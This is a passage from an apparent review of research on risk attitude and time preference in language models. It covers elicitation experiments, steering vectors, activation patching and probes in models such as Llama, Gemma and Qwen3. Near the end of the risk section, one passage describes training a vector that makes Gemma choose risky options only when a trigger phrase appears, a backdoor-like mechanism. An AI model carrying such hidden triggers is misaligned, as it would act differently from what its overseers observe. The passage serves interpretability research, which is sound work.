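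Researchers can't correct for a model's bias toward the first or second option by subtracting one fixed number per model. Qwen3 8B favored the first option by 0.3 logits on average on one set of portfolios, and the second by almost 1 logit on another.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Suppose a model picks portfolio B over portfolio A 73 percent of the time, or at odds of 2.7 to 1. Buchanan and Foster then add a portfolio C that is worse than both, say with a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 45. If C takes a tenth of the probability, B should fall to 66 percent and A to 24 percent, which keeps the odds at 2.7 to 1. If the odds change, the model's apparent risk attitude has changed too, even though A and B are the same.

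No model met this requirement. On a scale where 1 means no change in the odds, the scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. In the example, a change of that size against B would lower B's share of the choices between A and B from 73 to 15 percent.

The scores make Gemma 4 look much worse than Llama, partly because its logits respond more strongly to everything. An extra percentage point of return adds 1.48 logits in Gemma 4 and only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. At those rates, adding the third portfolio has about the same effect as 2 points of return in Gemma 4 and 4 points in Llama. An experiment by Buchanan and Foster supports this explanation. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same β but with increasingly large logit gaps, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. The models' general failure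 on this test is therefore informative, but their ranking is not very informative.

Changes in wording caused further problems. Buchanan and Foster repeated the experiment with two other prompts. One is compact and lists the two portfolios almost like a table, and the other replaces "choose" with "select" and "options" with "comparing". The table shows the estimates of β.

| Model | Original wording | Compact wording | Neutral synonyms |
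|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B barely change. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Zhang and colleagues looked for altruism, is the second most risk-averse of the seven under the original wording but nearly risk-neutral under the compact one. Between the portfolios with returns of 8 and 14 percent, it should choose the safer one under the original wording and the riskier one under the compact wording.

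Letting the models reason first didn't help much. In the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, the tendency to favor one position grew. β fell to 0.0050 in Llama 3.1 8B but rose to 0.0097 in Gemma 2 9B.

Training can remove much of this instability. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0045 and another toward 0.0001. On held-out portfolio pairs, they measured 0.0046 and 0.00009, and both versions treated identical portfolios almost symmetrically. The training objective directly penalised effects of order and of irrelevant options. An earlier objective, which focused on matching utility differences, produced the same two values of β but scores of only 0.59 and 0.36 when a third portfolio was added. So a model can have the intended risk attitude on average and still respond to factors unrelated to risk. The fine-tuned versions would also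 be good test cases for interpretability methods, because researchers know which preference was trained into them.

### Fairness and patience in different settings

Cook and colleagues found that models' social preferences are also regular but fragile. They estimated that models are more averse to unequal outcomes than people typically are in experiments. But presenting the division of money as a currency exchange shifted the models toward keeping more for themselves, and changing the description from the first person to the third also shifted their allocations systematically.

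It's debatable whether the currency result shows an unstable preference. The reframing hides the social side of the task, and a chooser who sees only an exchange of currencies has no reason to be generous, even if she cares about other people. A person might well behave the same way. But the result means that a component for altruism can't depend on the numbers alone and would also need to represent another party who stands to gain.

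Cook and colleagues also used control vectors (another name for steering vectors), which reliably pushed one-shot allocations toward the selfish optimum. Telling the model to adopt a persona had a more limited effect. A model's generosity can therefore depend heavily on framing and still respond predictably to changes to its activations.

For patience, they used a job-search task based on a standard model by the economist John McCall. The searcher receives one wage offer per period and either accepts it or waits for a better one. Suppose every month brings an offer of a permanent job at $10 or $20 an hour, with equal probability, and a searcher who refuses earns nothing that month. Whether she should accept $10 depends on her discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes a month later. She should wait for $20 if the factor is above two thirds and take the $10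 if it is below. An experimenter can infer a range for her discount factor from the offers she refuses.

Cook and colleagues recovered discount factors from models in this way, but the models' decisions were harder to reconcile with any single utility function than their allocations were. Steering also worked less well than in the one-shot games. Because the task is hard (even the two-wage example takes some algebra), inconsistent answers don't show whether the models had no stable patience to steer or had some but couldn't work out what it implied.

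### Newer models and expected value

Larger and more recent models are often steadier. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a preprint from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, presenting each amount 50 times. The sure amounts rise one token at a time, so a model that takes the flip over 9 tokens but prefers a sure 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. The estimate for OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Estimates for the smaller versions changed more erratically but were also close to neutral by GPT-5.6.

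The researchers then varied the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together. They also tried 68 changes to the text. With the most extreme fifth of the text changes excluded, every variation shifted the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 by less than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 0.95 tokens when the order changed and by 1.46 when the sure amounts appeared together rather than separately. Opus 5 is described in the paper as the more stable model, but the paper's figures are spreads, so higher numbers mean less stability. All four models are closed, so outside researchers can't search them for the source of this steadiness.

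Mikaelson and colleagues think the steadier models simply calculate expected values and choose the largest, which would give the same answer whatever the wording of the question. Consistent with this, early GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they wrote out their reasoning or saw all the offers at once, both of which make the comparison easier.

Better arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the change in newer models. The researchers collected 13,538 responses in which older and newer models from seven families chose the option with the lower expected value, and had other language models classify the reasoning. Most of the older models stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of these responses, and it was rarely wrong, but they then chose based on some detail of the scenario instead. Among responses that did follow expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether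 rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning is weak evidence of how a model chose, but here it fits the pattern in the choices.

Even the steady models don't always maximise expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when gambles were worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8 percent of the expected value to avoid uncertainty when they were worth $10 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5 percent at the lower stakes and 15 percent at the higher. Who receives the payoff can also matter. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.50 in both cases.

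The differences between tasks can be even larger in the small open-weight models that interpretability researchers tend to use. Qwen3 8B stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality in dollar gambles of every size from $10 to $10 million. In another set of dollar gambles, where losing the coin flip paid nothing, it always took the sure amount, even the lowest one offered. In the first set, the model was given the expected value and told to reason before answering, which may explain the difference. Either way, a component found with one of these tasks might not explain the model's choices in the other.

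Models' risk preferences are somewhat consistent in direction. None of the nine models that Mikaelson and colleagues profiled was clearly risk-averse in some settings and clearly risk-seeking in others, across 21 settings that included farming, medicine, pensions and an AI system's own computing resources. They left out a tenth model, Claude Opus 5.5, because it refused too many questions. It refused one question 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first.

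Some of the measured risk aversion may not be about risk. In one scenario, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45. Its explanation was that human oversight catches its errors and that more autonomy isn't something to maximise. The certainty-equivalent method records this choice as extreme risk aversion. If the explanation is accurate, Opus 5 would also choose 14 over a guaranteed 45, and a component for risk attitude would play no part in the choice.

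### How people compare

People's measured risk attitudes also depend on how researchers elicit them. Mikaelson and colleagues cite studies in which framing changed people's choices, and others in which most people were more cautious with real money than with hypothetical money. Buchanan and Foster consider it well established that people's risk preferences also differ between domains. For example, someone can gamble with her savings but not with her health. If inconsistent measurements ruled out an underlying attitude, they would rule it out in people too.

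Some of the variation in models' choices resembles variation in people's. Opus 5 becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, as people do, and this dependence on stakes is arguably part of the preference. A model that puts nearly all its probability on the letter A when both portfolios are identical shows a different kind of variation, which neither the stakes nor the domain could justify. An experimenter can average that effect out.

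People and models also differ in how they switch from a gamble to a sure amount. As the sure amount rises, people choose it more and more often, which economists usually describe as noise around a single threshold. Most of the recent models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested go from always gambling to never gambling within one step of that increase, as a fixed rule would.

All of these choices are hypothetical. Mikaelson and colleagues cite Gu, Wang and Han (2025) and Slama and colleagues (2026) as evidence that models' stated preferences don't correlate strongly with their behavior as agents. A component that controls answers to a questionnaire may have little influence on how a model manages an actual portfolio.

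### What would be left to locate

A model that multiplies 20 by one half and compares the result with 9 needs components for arithmetic and comparison. It doesn't need a separate component for its risk attitude, because comparing unadjusted expected values is already risk neutral. Researchers might still find a direction that makes such a model take more risks, because it must be able to follow a user's instruction to do so. That direction would represent an attitude the model can adopt on request, and might be inactive otherwise.

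A better target might be whatever determines when the model relies on the calculation and when the scenario overrides it. Mikaelson and colleagues compared two kinds of scenario in which models were risk-averse. In some, the bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing. In others, it was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue. Rewording the prompt shifted the certainty equivalent by 1 to 6 percent of the payoff range in the bridge-type scenarios, and by 15 to 24 percent in the others. They tentatively suggest that choices are stable when the prompt leaves only one sensible rule to apply, whether that is maximising the average or never crossing a threshold. A researcher looking for a risk component in the bridge-type scenarios might instead find the part of the model that recognises thresholds.

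Unstable choices don't prove that there is no single component. When the compact wording lowers Llama 3.1 8B's β from 0.0091 to 0.0002, the same component may be responding to a different input, or other components may be determining the choice. Patching a candidate component from the original wording into the compact one, over many pairs of portfolios, could help distinguish these explanations. If β rose back toward 0.009, the component would be sufficient to produce much of the difference. If β stayed near zero, the wording would be acting mainly through something else. Buchanan and Foster recorded only the models' logits, which can't settle the question.

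## Is there an internal component for risk attitude?

Researchers have found directions in several open-weight models that make them choose riskier or safer options. The best evidence comes from a gambling experiment on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, in which adding a direction raised the models' bets and removing it lowered them. It is less certain that any of these directions represents a risk attitude, because a model may also take more risks when it detects less danger or overestimates the gamble's payoff.

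### Noticing risk and paying to avoid it

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes risk attitude in people as the way they translate perceived uncertainty into action. On this description, people perceive the risk first, and their attitude then affects what they do. For example, a climber with a relaxed attitude to risk may know exactly how dangerous a route is and climb it anyway.

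A component for the concept of risk would respond to text about danger or uncertainty, while a component for risk attitude would change how much expected value the model gives up to avoid uncertainty. Asking a model how risky bungee jumping is mostly tests the concept. Offering it a choice between a sure $45 and a coin flip for $100 mostly tests the attitude, because the question already states the odds.

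Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, can help to separate the two. It computes two scores from the hit rate H (the share of real dangers that someone flags) and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve. The score d′ measures how well someone tells danger from safety, and c measures how much evidence they need before raising an alarm.

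*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that reads images, on photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model flagged only 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. Zhou then added a direction for fear, derived from emotional scenes that contained no damaged buildings. With it, the model flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings and, as the reported scores imply, about 10 of the others. Its c, which measures reluctance to flag, fell from 1.35 to −0.16. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguished unsafe buildings from the others, also fell, from 1.52 to 1.03. A random direction of the same length and a direction for happiness had no significant effect.

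The model worked in two stages, first describing the photographs and then deciding. Steering only the first stage produced 94 percent of the effect, so the fear direction seems to have worked mainly by changing the descriptions, perhaps by making them more alarming. The second stage would then flag more buildings even if its attitude stayed the same, which would look like a change in attitude.

### A vector from Gemma's own choices

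Zhu and colleagues tried to build a vector from the attitude itself, using the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each question offered two gambles with the same possible prizes of $0, $50 and $100 but different probabilities. They kept the gamble Gemma picked, replaced the other with a random new one, and asked again. They shuffled the order of the gambles each time and gave Gemma no record of its earlier choices.

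This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that can't be written down directly. It assumes that Gemma switches from its current gamble z to a new gamble z′ with probability

A = π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

where π is a positive number that measures how attractive a gamble is. Suppose π is 2 for a sure $50 and 1 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. Gemma then picks the sure $50 two thirds of the time when it meets the other gamble. If these were the only two gambles, the chain would hold the sure $50 twice as often in the long run. With many gambles, the number of times the chain visits each region gives a map of π. Zhu and colleagues smoothed the 3,000 choices into such a map.

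They then showed Gemma each gamble on its own, asked for one word on how much it appealed, and recorded the activations. From these activations, they predicted each gamble's height on the map using Lasso, a form of linear regression. Lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights (Σ|wᵢ|), whereas ridge regression penalises their squares, and this sets many of the Lasso weights to exactly zero. They scaled the remaining weights to a length of 1 to form the steering vector.

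For comparison, they built a second vector the same way from certainty equivalents, by asking Gemma for the most it would pay to play each gamble. A third vector was the average activation for 20 words such as "danger" and "gamble", minus the average for 19 words such as "safety" and "guarantee".

Zhu and colleagues tested the vectors on four choices: an 80 percent chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, a 5 percent chance of $100 against a sure $5, and the same two choices with losses instead of gains. The two vectors based on Gemma's behaviour moved the model toward the gamble when added and toward the sure amount when subtracted.

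The word vector had little effect on these choices, but it had more effect when Gemma rated how risky 150 real-world activities were, from 1 to 7. Subtracting it changed the ratings more than subtracting the certainty-equivalent vector did, though less than subtracting the vector from the Markov chain. We would expect this if the word vector captures the concept of danger more than the attitude to it.

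The vector from the Markov chain affected both kinds of task and the text that Gemma wrote. When completing a sentence about riding a motorcycle, Gemma called it "a very exhilarating experience" with the vector added and wrote that it "is not for everyone" with the vector subtracted. Steering with the vector also led Gemma to describe stealing a cable connection as a "slightly more minor offense" than other theft, which suggests that the vector affects moral disapproval too.

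Another problem with reading this vector as a risk attitude is that much of the map probably reflects the gambles' expected values. A gamble with an 80 percent chance of $100 and a 10 percent chance of $50 has an expected value of $85, while one with those two probabilities swapped has an expected value of $50. Anyone who likes money and isn't extremely averse to risk will choose the first. A vector fitted to that map could therefore make gambles seem more lucrative without changing Gemma's attitude to risk. Fitting the regression only to gambles with the same expected value would remove this explanation. For example, a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing both have an expected value of $50, so a consistent preference between them would show an attitude to risk.

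The transfer between tasks is also limited evidence for a single component, because Zhu and colleagues computed a separate vector for each layer and reported the layer that worked best in each task. For the Markov-chain method, this was layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings, so the two results don't show that one direction controls both. The vectors from the chain and from certainty equivalents should also agree if they capture the same attitude, but their correlation was 0.64 at layer 41 and −0.63 at layer 1.

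In a repeat of the experiment, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 always took the gamble. None of the vectors noticeably changed that choice, but they still shifted the model's risk ratings.

### Directions that predict bets and directions that change them

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30 percent of the time. Each dollar bet loses 10 cents on average, so a model that keeps playing gives up expected value to take on risk. Starting with $100, Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 0.4 percent of games when every bet was $10 and in 72 percent when it could choose its bets.

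Lee and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders to extract features from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 200 features that best tracked how aggressively a model bet, after removing the effects of its balance and the number of rounds played, and fitted a ridge regression to them. On new slot-machine games, the features explained 17 percent of the variance in Gemma and 11 percent in Llama, which is modest but well above chance.

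Pushing the activations along the direction this regression used did not change the bets. Lee and colleagues then built another direction from the bets. They scored each round by how large the bet was compared with the model's usual bet at the same balance and stage of the game, then subtracted the average activation of the lowest-scoring quarter of rounds from that of the highest-scoring quarter. Adding this direction at six consecutive layers raised the share of its balance that each model bet, by more than random directions of the same size did. Removing it lowered the share by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in Llama. Even the largest push was only 9 percent of the typical length of the activations at each layer, so it probably didn't work by disrupting the model.

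This is the strongest evidence so far for a component behind risk-taking, because steering with the direction could raise the models' bets and their usual bets partly depended on it. However, Lee and colleagues picked the six layers where steering changed the bets most, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would at layers chosen in advance.

Larger bets could also reflect a tendency to choose larger numbers rather than a preference for risk. Results from a second task that Lee and colleagues ran on Gemma help address this concern. The model chose between a safe exit and three losing investments, and the most and least variable investments had the same expected loss. All the directions tested on the slot machine and the investments had the predicted effect, including some built on the other task. The only failures were on a third game, a roulette-like wheel, where even the direction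 built on that game didn't work. Gemma already spun the wheel in 82 percent of rounds, which left little room for an increase. Seven of the ten tests succeeded, one fewer than the pass mark Lee and colleagues had set beforehand.

Some of what Lee and colleagues steered may also be a tendency to chase losses rather than a general attitude to risk. Llama went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it chose one bet and had to keep it, and in 85 percent when it could choose again each round. A general taste for risk should have shown up in the single choice as well.

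A direction can also be easy to read from a model's activations and have almost no effect on risk-taking. People tend to gamble more after a loss that is still open than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this effect in Gemma 3 4B. They built a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open, and it separated the two cases in new prompts too. But steering along it left the median bet unchanged at every strength. The average bet, on a scale from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered toward "settled" or toward "open", so the increase is probably a side effect of disturbing the model's activations.

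The betting test doesn't establish that Gemma ignores this information when it bets. The test was weak because the direction barely controlled the judgement it was built to represent. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly, in another test, whether each outcome was settled, a large push toward "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 percent.

The result fits a wider pattern in which information about risk is easy to find in activations that don't control the choice. Yap's probe predicted risk attitude but didn't steer it, and *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) reports risk features that respond strongly where a model processes a risky fact but not at all where it produces its decision.

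### A risk attitude added by training

Another way to get a direction for risk is to train one into the model. Betley and colleagues (2025) used 288 two-option questions to train some models to always pick the risky option and others to always pick the safe one. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or cautious to match, although no training question had asked for a self-description. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* and examined what the training had changed.

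Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original parameters unchanged. An add-on to the MLP step of one layer worked as well as add-ons to every layer. They then recorded what the single-layer add-on added to the activations, both on a training question and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The added vectors nearly always lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or -1, so the fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector. In the model trained to be safe, the words most similar to this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Training a vector directly, without the fine-tuning, changed the model's self-descriptions at least as well.

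They suggest that, before this training, the model already has a general representation of risk-taking or caution that many of its circuits use, and that the training draws on it. This would explain why training on a few hundred multiple-choice questions also changes how the model describes itself.

Everything after the add-on is unchanged from the untrained model, so those layers must already produce more cautious choices when activations shift in this direction. But the untrained model's activations may hardly vary along this direction when the model chooses between gambles, in which case the direction would explain none of its ordinary choices. More than one change may produce the required answers, and training could arrive at any of them. In preliminary experiments on this task, a directly trained vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one taken from the fine-tuned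 model.

A better test of the hypothesis would use the untrained model. Researchers could check whether its activations along the direction predict its own choices, and whether removing the direction changes those choices, as Lee and colleagues did for betting.

It's also unclear whether the training instils an attitude to risk or only the concept. A vector that makes words like "cautious" more likely will tend to make the model describe itself as cautious, even if it does nothing else. The training does target choices, but it teaches a rule that ignores the size of the payoffs. A model that always takes the safe option would prefer a sure $1 to an even chance of $100, whereas most risk-averse people would take the gamble.

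Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma choose the risky option only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They added the vector whether or not the phrase was there, and Gemma still chose as intended almost every time on new prompts of the same kind. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the later attention steps draw on, so that those steps pick up the trigger if there is one. A constant vector therefore doesn't have to work by raising or lowering one attitude.

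### Curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting

Even in people, a risk attitude may not be one thing. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, divides it into three parts. In a common version:

value of gaining x = x^ρ

value of losing x = −λx^ρ

weight given to a probability p = w(p)

The curvature ρ is below 1 if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The loss aversion λ is above 1 if losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one pleases. The function w describes how people distort probabilities, for example by treating a 5 percent chance as if it were larger. Someone with λ = 2, ρ = 1 and undistorted probabilities would turn down a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100, because they value it at 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45, even though the bet makes money on average.

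A model might not need a separate component for curvature. If it represents how much it values each outcome, and these values rise more slowly as the amounts grow, that alone will make it avoid gambles. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that linear probes can read a value for each outcome from models' activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as values fitted directly to those choices. The measurements in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* don't separate how models value a good from their attitude to risk, as the paper acknowledges. They also rely on even odds, so they provide little evidence about how models weight other probabilities.

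Daniel Bernoulli proposed a curved utility function to explain the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that is the first flip, $4 if it is the second, $8 if it is the third, and so on. The expected value is infinite, yet people will pay only a little to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues gave the game to 28 language models (*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, 2026), and in one set of runs the median bid was $10. When they limited the game to 20 flips, which can only make it worse for the player, most of the models bid $21, the expected value of the shorter game.

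No fixed curvature can explain paying more for a worse game. The models seem to have calculated the expected value when it was finite and defaulted to a modest number when it wasn't. The "mechanism" in the paper's title refers to such patterns across prompts, since Huang and colleagues didn't examine activations. But their result matters for studies that do, because a component that produces the $10 bid may have nothing to do with weighing risk.

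A literature search found no study that locates separate components for curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) comes closest, fitting the three parts separately while steering Qwen3-4B with a vector for fear. Without steering, and with reasoning switched on, the model valued money almost linearly, weighted probabilities at their stated values and showed little loss aversion, so it had little risk attitude to locate. The fear vector changed all three parts. It lowered the curvature parameter ρ, made the model underweight small and moderate probabilities, and made it demand an extra gain before accepting any possible loss.

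One vector that moves all three parts could mean that they share a mechanism, or that fear acts on several mechanisms at once. Two of the three changes could even be the same change measured twice. Tak and colleagues use the weighting function w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α). For a gamble that pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing, the certainty equivalent S is then

S = G × exp(−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α)

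Only the ratio β/ρ appears, so halving ρ has the same effect as doubling β. A chooser with ρ = 0.5 and accurate probabilities (β = 1) values an even chance of $100 at $25. So does a chooser with ρ = 1 and β = 2, and the two agree about every other gamble of this kind. The amount of noise in choices at different stakes helps somewhat to separate ρ from β, but not much if the model almost always gives the same answer when a question is repeated.

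Loss aversion is easier to isolate, and many models seem to have little of it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values of λ scattered around 1, from 0.88 to 1.585, far below the human benchmark. Models can still respond strongly when outcomes are described as losses. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), all six models chose the safe option less often when the prompt described the outcomes as losses rather than gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The two results are compatible because λ measures how a model weighs a gain against a loss within one gamble, while the framing experiment describes the same outcomes in two ways. A researcher who contrasted gain prompts with loss prompts might therefore find a direction for framing and mistake it for loss aversion.

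Gambles with two different prizes can separate curvature from probability weighting. If the losing side of the coin flip pays $50 instead of nothing, the chooser with ρ = 0.5 values the gamble at about $73 and the one with β = 2 at $62.50. A steering vector that acts only on curvature would then produce a different pattern of choices from one that acts only on weighting. Many of the gambles Zhu and colleagues used for their map are of this type. In that map, Gemma's preferences resembled neither the predictions of expected utility theory, which has only curvature, nor those of prospect theory at the one set of parameters they tested.

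## Is there an internal component for time preference?

Researchers have searched for time preference in more detail than for risk attitude, though only in one family of models, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of a 4-billion-parameter version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that affect its choices between sooner and later payoffs. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered a 32-billion-parameter version and made it much more or much less willing to wait for money. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Shenk worked on both and they use similar training questions.

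Both studies show that the models represent how far in the future an outcome is, and that researchers can use this representation to change the models' choices. It is less clear that either study found a preference for sooner or later rewards.

### Telling short-term text from long-term text

The probes and steering vectors in both studies come from pairs of answers to the same question. In one pair, the answers differ on whether innovation should aim for "products we can ship this quarter" or "technologies that matter in 20 years". A second set of pairs avoids time words, for example by contrasting "firefighting and troubleshooting" with "culture-building and capability development" as what an organisation should focus on.

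Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained their probes on the second set. They gave the model a question followed by one of its two answers and recorded the activation at the answer's last token. The best probe, at layer 26, classified 99.2 percent of new answers correctly. It also correctly classified more than 95 percent of the answers in the first set without retraining.

The labels describe the answers, not the model's own choices. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, while short-term ones tend to be more local and reactive. A probe could rely on any of these differences.

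### How a deadline reaches the answer

The causal evidence comes from another set of prompts. In one, the head of a household chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. The model picks the $20,000 when the prompt includes a request for the greatest benefit within 8 months, and the $500,000 without that request.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched 71 pairs of prompts of this kind. The attention step of layer 24 had the largest effect. Overwriting its output with the output from the other prompt removed about 56 percent of the difference between the two runs. Copying it in the opposite direction restored much less, so this step is closer to necessary than sufficient. The attention step of layer 21 and the MLP steps of layers 31 and 35 had the next largest effects. In one pair they examined token by token, attention carried the information from the words that state the deadline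 to the place where the answer begins.

Four methods (the probes, the patching, and two gradient rankings on different prompts) agreed on layers 17 to 35, but that range is more than half of the model's 36 layers. The attention step of layer 24 narrows the location further, because it stood out in all three methods that can single out an attention step. Still, the influence is spread widely. In the gradient ranking on the short questions, no attention head or MLP neuron accounted for more than about 1 percent of the total.

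It also seems to be more spread out in larger models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The most important attention steps were always 60 to 70 percent of the way through the model. Copying in just one of these steps restored around 90 percent of the difference in the smallest models, but only 18 to 30 percent in those with 4 billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are less reliable because some of them barely distinguished the two prompts.

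The main problem with reading these results as evidence about time preference is that a deadline can determine the choice regardless of how patient the chooser is. When the benefit has to arrive within 8 months, even a perfectly patient chooser takes the $20,000, because the $500,000 would come too late. In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts stated a deadline, so patching these pairs mostly shows how the model applies a stated deadline.

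The patching evidence that bears most directly on time preference comes from only 10 pairs, in which neither prompt had a deadline and the choice therefore depended on the model's default patience. In these pairs, attention at layers 21 and 22 had a sharp effect and the MLP steps had little. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the late MLP steps may process the deadline and have little to do with the preference itself.

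### From many time spans to two choices

To see how the model represents deadlines, Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded its activations on 4,588 investment prompts. The deadlines ranged from one second to five centuries, and some prompts had none. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. At the most informative positions, the first of these directions captured 44 to 71 percent of the variation. Activations for different deadlines formed clusters, ordered from the shortest deadline to the longest, and the clusters seemed to lie on a curved surface.

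The curvature matters for steering because a steering vector always pushes in a straight line. Suppose deadlines of a month, a year and a decade correspond to the points (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), which lie on a quarter circle. The straight line from a month to a decade passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is not on the curve and doesn't correspond to any deadline. Continuing past the decade leads to (−0.5, 1.5), which is even further from the curve. A strong push can therefore produce activations that the model never computes by itself. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that this is why their model's text became incoherent at a steering strength of 60. They caution that they judged the curvature from flat projections of a space with 2,560 dimensions, and such projections can distort shapes.

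The model then reduces all these time spans to two options. At the marker that ends the user's turn, the activations are ordered by deadline, but those that lead to a short-term choice overlap with those that lead to a long-term one. Three tokens later, as the assistant's turn begins, the two groups are clearly separate. The attention outputs change shape over the same few tokens, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues think attention turns the deadline into a choice there.

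The plots alone don't establish this. At the start of the assistant's turn, the two groups are already separated in the model's early layers, although patching had little effect before about layer 19. The early separation may just reflect the deadlines, since prompts with short deadlines usually lead to short-term choices. Patching supports the claim that attention carries the relevant information, but it doesn't establish the exact token at which a choice forms.

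### The best layer for reading and the best layer for steering

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built a steering vector at layer 26, where their probe was most accurate, and added it at each layer from 19 to 27. They scored its effect on 20 new questions by the model's probability of giving the long-term answer relative to the short-term one. Steering at a strength of 20 raised the score from 0.17 to about 0.7 at layers 19 to 22, but only to 0.40 at layer 26.

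The best result came from layer 22 at a strength of 50, where the score rose by 1.22 to 1.39. The score is logarithmic and e^1.22 is about 3.4, so the paper describes the increase as 3.4 times the relative odds of the long-term answer. Because the score averages over the tokens of each answer, this is the change for a typical token, and it doesn't mean the model would pick the long-term option 3.4 times as often.

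Free text followed the same pattern. A Claude model rated answers to 13 open questions from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). At a strength of 50, steering at layer 22 raised the average rating by 2.2 points when applied in one direction and lowered it by 4.0 when applied in the other. At layer 26, the shifts were +1.0 and −0.1.

This mismatch shows that a researcher can't choose where to intervene by finding the most accurate probe. A plausible explanation is that a push at layer 20 still passes through the attention steps of layers 21 and 24, which had the largest effects in the patching experiment, while a push at layer 26 comes after both. The information is still readable at layer 26 because it stays in the residual stream, but the model has already done much of the work of passing it on to the answer.

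The mismatch doesn't imply that the model has one component for representing time and another for acting on it. Reading accuracy was already above 95 percent from about layer 17, and its peak of 99.2 percent, or one error in 120 test answers, was only slightly higher. Layers 19 to 22 are therefore good for both reading and steering. Later layers remain readable, but steering them has less effect.

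The larger model also has a mismatch between the layers where probing and steering work best, but in the opposite direction. Mráz and Shenk built a separate vector for each of seven of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B. Used as a probe, the vector was most accurate at layer 24 for answers with time words and at layer 32 for answers without them. Steering had the largest effect on two-option questions at layer 44, well after both of those layers. When Mráz and Shenk instead asked the model about money and sampled several answers to each question, steering had the smallest effect at layer 44 and the largest at layer 32. The best layer for steering therefore depends on the task, so it would be a mistake to treat any of these layers as the location of the model's time preference.

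### Other uses of the same layers

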